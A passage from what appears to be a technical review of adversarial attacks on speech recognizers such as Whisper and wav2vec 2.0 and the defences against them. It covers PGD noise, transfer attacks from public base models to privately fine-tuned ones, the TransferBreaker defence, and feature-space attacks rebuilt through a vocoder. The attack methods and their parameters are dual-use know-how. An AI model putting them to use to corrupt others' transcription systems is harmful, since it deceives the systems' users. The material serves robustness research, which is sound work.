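| Nothing | 4.5% | 63.6% | 97.8% | 40.7% | 100.6% | 16.5% |
| Recognizer | 4.7% | 40.4% | 68.8% | 91.1% | 102.0% | 10.0% |
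| Recognizer and denoiser | 5.2% | 12.2% | 62.4% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 48.9% |
| Denoiser only | 5.6% | 10.3% | 25.4% | 100.1% | 82.8% | 93.2% |

With both networks trained, the WER was 12.2% under the kind of attack used in training, but 500 steps under the same limit raised it to 62.4%. Seven steps of PGD only roughly approximate the maximum in the formula. Training can lower the loss they reach by making the recognizer less sensitive to noise, or by distorting the gradients so that a short search misses more damaging perturbations. A longer search can still find them.

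The protection also weakens beyond the limits used in training. At a limit of 0.1, the fine-tuned recognizer's transcripts were closer to the attacker's sentences than the undefended recognizer's were. That is a very loud attack, since the limit guarantees the 10-second example recording an SNR of only −4.4 dB, compared with 15.6 dB at a limit of 0.01. Joshi and colleagues ran 500 steps only at these two limits, so the table doesn't show how well the defences would work against a long attack at 30 dB.

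Training only the denoiser gave the best results, but they may overstate its robustness. At a limit of 0.1, a single FGSM step raised that version's WER to 90.1%, which was higher than the WER after 500 steps of PGD. The PGD attack was targeted at a particular sentence, so it didn't directly maximise errors, but it also failed to produce that sentence. The search may have got stuck, as it did on the recognizer trained with label smoothing.

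Before this fine-tuning, the researchers had trained the denoiser on a stored collection of attacks. This training did not make it robust to an attacker who adapts to it. When the 500-step attack used gradients through that denoiser, the WER was 94.1% at a limit of 0.01.

### Attacks that carry over from a public model

Stored or fixed attacks make more sense if the attacker can't adapt. Nafez and colleagues studied such a case in October 2026. Many organisations fine-tune a public model such as Whisper on their own recordings and keep the new weights private. An attacker who has only the public model computes PGD noise on it, with an SNR of at least 27 dB, and uses that noise against the private model without querying it.

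Keeping the weights private gave little protection. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on about 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and language, the attack raised the WER from 16.4% to 92.6%. It transferred much better than attacks did between the unrelated recognizers discussed earlier. In a separate experiment on Polish parliamentary speech, increasing the fine-tuning data from 30 to 1,000 hours lowered the WER under attack by only 4 to 5 points, to about 82%.

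The errors are not always obvious to a reader. Under attack, Whisper transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a subtitle credit followed by a thank-you for watching. CTC models tended to break words into misspelled fragments instead.

### The three parts of TransferBreaker

Nafez and colleagues propose a defence called TransferBreaker, which starts by training on perturbations from the fixed base model. Standard adversarial fine-tuning instead attacks the model as its weights change during training, and tries to protect it against perturbations in every direction. For small perturbations under a per-sample limit ε, the worst attack raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values. For the three-sample gradient used earlier, (3, −4, 12), the increase is 19ε.

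An attacker who has only the base model follows the signs of the base model's gradient instead. If those signs are +, − and −, the private model's loss changes by ε × (3 + 4 − 12) = −5ε, so the attack helps the recognizer. Training therefore only has to make the private model insensitive to changes in the directions given by the base model's gradient, which is easier. But the private model's own gradient can stay as large as before, and an attacker who obtains that model can still raise the loss by 19ε.

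The next part is **a penalty on shifts in the internal representation**. Nafez and colleagues had noticed that recordings with more errors also had encoder outputs further from those of the clean recording. The penalty is

(1/d) · ‖h_private(x + δ) − h_base(x)‖₂²

where h is the encoder's output and d the number of values in it. The reference is the frozen base model's output for the clean recording. If both outputs came from the model in training, it could reduce the penalty to zero by giving every recording the same output. A version that used the private model's own clean output, but held it fixed in each update, avoided this problem and still did slightly worse.

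Finally, the defence uses **mixed gradients** against attackers who apply the same training method to other recordings and compute noise on the resulting substitute model. Some of the attacks used in training combine the gradients of the base model and the current private model. The private model's share rises from 5% in the first of ten steps to 50% in the last, which favours noise that works on both models.

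Each batch uses either base-model noise or mixed noise, chosen at random. The training loss is the loss on the clean recording, plus 4 times the loss on the attacked one, plus 2.5 times the penalty. The training noise has a minimum SNR of 22 dB, so its amplitude can be up to 1.8 times the limit in the main tests. A pass through the data takes 5.20 hours on Whisper medium, compared with 2.91 hours for standard adversarial fine-tuning.

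### Results against noise from the base model

TransferBreaker lowered the average WER under attack from 92.6% to 27.8%, while standard adversarial fine-tuning lowered it to 42.8%. On clean speech, the average WER was 18.9% with TransferBreaker, 20.3% with standard adversarial fine-tuning, and 16.4% with ordinary fine-tuning. If clean and attacked speech are weighted as before, TransferBreaker has a lower average WER than ordinary fine-tuning once about 4% of recordings contain this attack.

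The next table compares it with other defences on Whisper medium. The diffusion purifier is from Kühne and colleagues, and CleanUNet is a general speech denoiser.

| Defence | Polish, no attack | Polish, attacked | Portuguese, no attack | Portuguese, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6% | 86.7% | 12.5% | 83.6% |
| + CleanUNet | 10.9% | 64.2% | 14.2% | 62.5% |
| + diffusion purifier | 23.1% | 51.8% | 29.4% | 54.4% |
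| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 12.9% | 44.0% | 16.1% | 42.9% |
| TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 24.2% | 15.1% | 21.7% |

The two preprocessing defences did worst under attack, even though the attacker ignored them when computing the noise. The purifier also more than doubled the error rate on clean speech. Doubling the number of passes in standard adversarial fine-tuning lowered its Polish WER under attack only from 44.0% to 41.5%, so a lack of training time doesn't explain the gap.

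Nafez and colleagues repeated the attack in Polish on Whisper medium and wav2vec 2.0, with minimum SNRs of 17, 22, 27, 32 and 37 dB. They plot the results and describe TransferBreaker as robust over the whole range, but give exact error rates only for 27 dB. At 27 dB, TransferBreaker lowered the WER on wav2vec 2.0 from 86.2% to 24.8%, a reduction similar to the one on Whisper. The noise was always generated using the base model, so the graph doesn't show how well the defence works at other SNRs against an attacker who knows more.

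### Attackers who copy the defence

TransferBreaker loses most of its advantage over standard adversarial fine-tuning against better-informed attackers. The table gives WERs for Whisper medium in Polish with different parts of the defence. "Ordinary PGD" means attacks on the current private model, as in standard adversarial fine-tuning.

| Used in training | No attack | Noise from the base model | Noise from a substitute |
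|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model noise | 11.0% | 22.4% | 57.6% |
| Base-model noise, penalty | 10.8% | 19.5% | 56.6% |
| Base-model noise, ordinary PGD | 13.1% | 30.2% | 46.8% |
| Base-model noise, mixed gradients | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.8% |
| All three parts of TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 24.2% | 44.1% |

The gradient example suggests that a recognizer trained only on base-model noise remains vulnerable to attacks made with a substitute model. Training with mixed gradients reduces this weakness, but ordinary PGD does almost as well. Most of the gain seems to come from attacking the private model during training, and mixing the gradients adds only about a point here.

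Averaged over three models in Polish and Portuguese, the WER under the substitute attack was 43.1% for TransferBreaker and 45.0% for standard adversarial fine-tuning. Nafez and colleagues give no intervals, because repeating the training would cost too much, so the two-point difference may not be reliable.

Noise computed on a substitute trained on the same recordings as the private model, with only the random seed changed, raised the WER for Whisper medium in Polish to 48.6%, compared with 57.5% for noise computed on the private model itself. The attack on the private model took 50 steps, and the researchers ran 1,000-step PGD only with noise from the base model. A longer attack on the private model might well do more damage, given what 500 steps did to the recognizers that Joshi and colleagues trained.

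### Perturbing features instead of samples

All these attacks add noise to the waveform. In June 2026, *Beyond Waveform Robustness* tested Whisper small against the feature attack mentioned earlier. A frozen network, WavLM, turns the recording into a sequence of feature vectors that describe the speech sounds. The attack adds a perturbation to these vectors, and a frozen vocoder turns the result back into audio:

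x_adv = V(E(x) + δ)

Here E is WavLM, V is the vocoder, and the norm of δ is at most 10% of the norm of E(x). The attack runs for 50 steps to raise Whisper's loss on the correct transcript. An added penalty discourages energy above 6,000 Hz and features that jump from frame to frame.

The researchers computed every attack on the undefended Whisper small, then tested the resulting audio on versions defended by four kinds of adversarial training. The table gives WERs on English audiobooks. MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM are multi-step attacks related to PGD and designed to transfer better, and SlothSpeech is meant to make transcripts long.

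| Attack | Undefended | Four adversarially trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7–5.9% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.1–9.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 77.7% | 16.2–17.0% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8% | 30.3–39.1% |
| Silencing snippet (*Muting Whisper*) | 99.5% | 5.9–6.1% |
| SlothSpeech | 39.5% | 8.7–9.4% |
| Feature attack | 75.4% | 67.2–71.3% |

Adversarial training almost completely stopped the silencing snippet and removed most of the damage from PGD and SlothSpeech. VMI-FGSM remained effective, and the feature attack lost only a few points. The vocoder alone does not explain the feature attack's success, because without the term that raises Whisper's loss, the rebuilt audio gave the undefended recognizer a WER of only 6.6%.

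The low figures for PGD come from attacks that did not use the new weights, so they don't show that adversarial training stops PGD in general. The feature attack didn't use the new weights either, but it still worked. It also raised the WER of undefended HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 models to about 40%. In a small test with a loudspeaker and smartphones, the WER was 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for clean speech.

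In principle, developers could also train against the feature attack by putting it inside the maximum in the training objective. The study did not test this. Training would be slow because the attack takes about ten seconds per recording for 50 steps, and the recognizer might still be vulnerable to an attack through another encoder and vocoder.

### Is an SNR limit fair to such attacks?

A test limited to high SNRs might exclude the feature attack even if the audio sounds natural. For example, a vocoder may reproduce the right pitches with slightly different timing. Delaying a 1,000 Hz tone by a quarter of a millisecond gives an SNR of −3 dB, although a listener would hear the same tone. Even a good reconstruction with no attack in it could therefore fall below a 27 dB minimum.

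The researchers report no SNR and argue that matching norms exactly makes no sense across such different attacks. Instead, they used the most damaging settings for each attack that still scored at least 2.5 on three computed measures of speech quality. This rule favored the waveform attacks. PGD's limit was 0.02, which guarantees an SNR of only 9.5 dB for the example recording, while the feature attack scored higher than PGD on all three measures.

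In a listening test, ten volunteers could not distinguish 86% of the attacked recordings from the originals in direct comparison. The volunteers' transcripts of the attacked audio had a WER of 5.5%, so the speech remained easy to understand. The study gives no result for pairs of identical recordings, which would have shown how often the volunteers imagined a difference.

An SNR limit is reasonable for comparing defences against added noise, but a low WER at 27 dB is not evidence that a model resists an attack that rebuilds the waveform. To evaluate defences against that kind of attack, researchers need to use listening tests to match the attacks and include rebuilt but unattacked speech as a control.

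### Targeted attacks are mostly missing

Neither of the 2026 studies tests targeted attacks. Nafez and colleagues point out that a strong enough guarantee against untargeted attacks would also rule out targeted ones, because a recognizer that always outputs the correct transcript can't output the attacker's. They say they provide no such guarantee. Their defended models still make many errors under attack, and PGD can miss noise that a Carlini-Wagner attack finds, as it did on undefended Whisper models.

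There is no measurement of the SNR at which a Carlini-Wagner attack makes TransferBreaker output the attacker's chosen sentence. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* calls this SNR the most interesting metric for the attack. Without it, nobody can tell whether TransferBreaker makes a targeted attacker use 3 dB more noise or 20 dB more.

Targeted noise almost never transferred between the unrelated recognizers discussed earlier. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, suggests this may be because the chosen transcript is very far from the original one in the recognizer's decision space. But fine-tuned models are much closer to their base models than unrelated recognizers are to each other, so those failures are weak evidence that targeted noise won't transfer between a base model and its fine-tuned versions.

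The 2022 experiments by Joshi and colleagues include targeted attacks, but these use PGD with a fixed limit on the perturbation. At a limit of 0.01, adversarial training kept the attacker's sentences out of the transcripts, but the fine-tuned recognizer still got more than two thirds of the speaker's words wrong.
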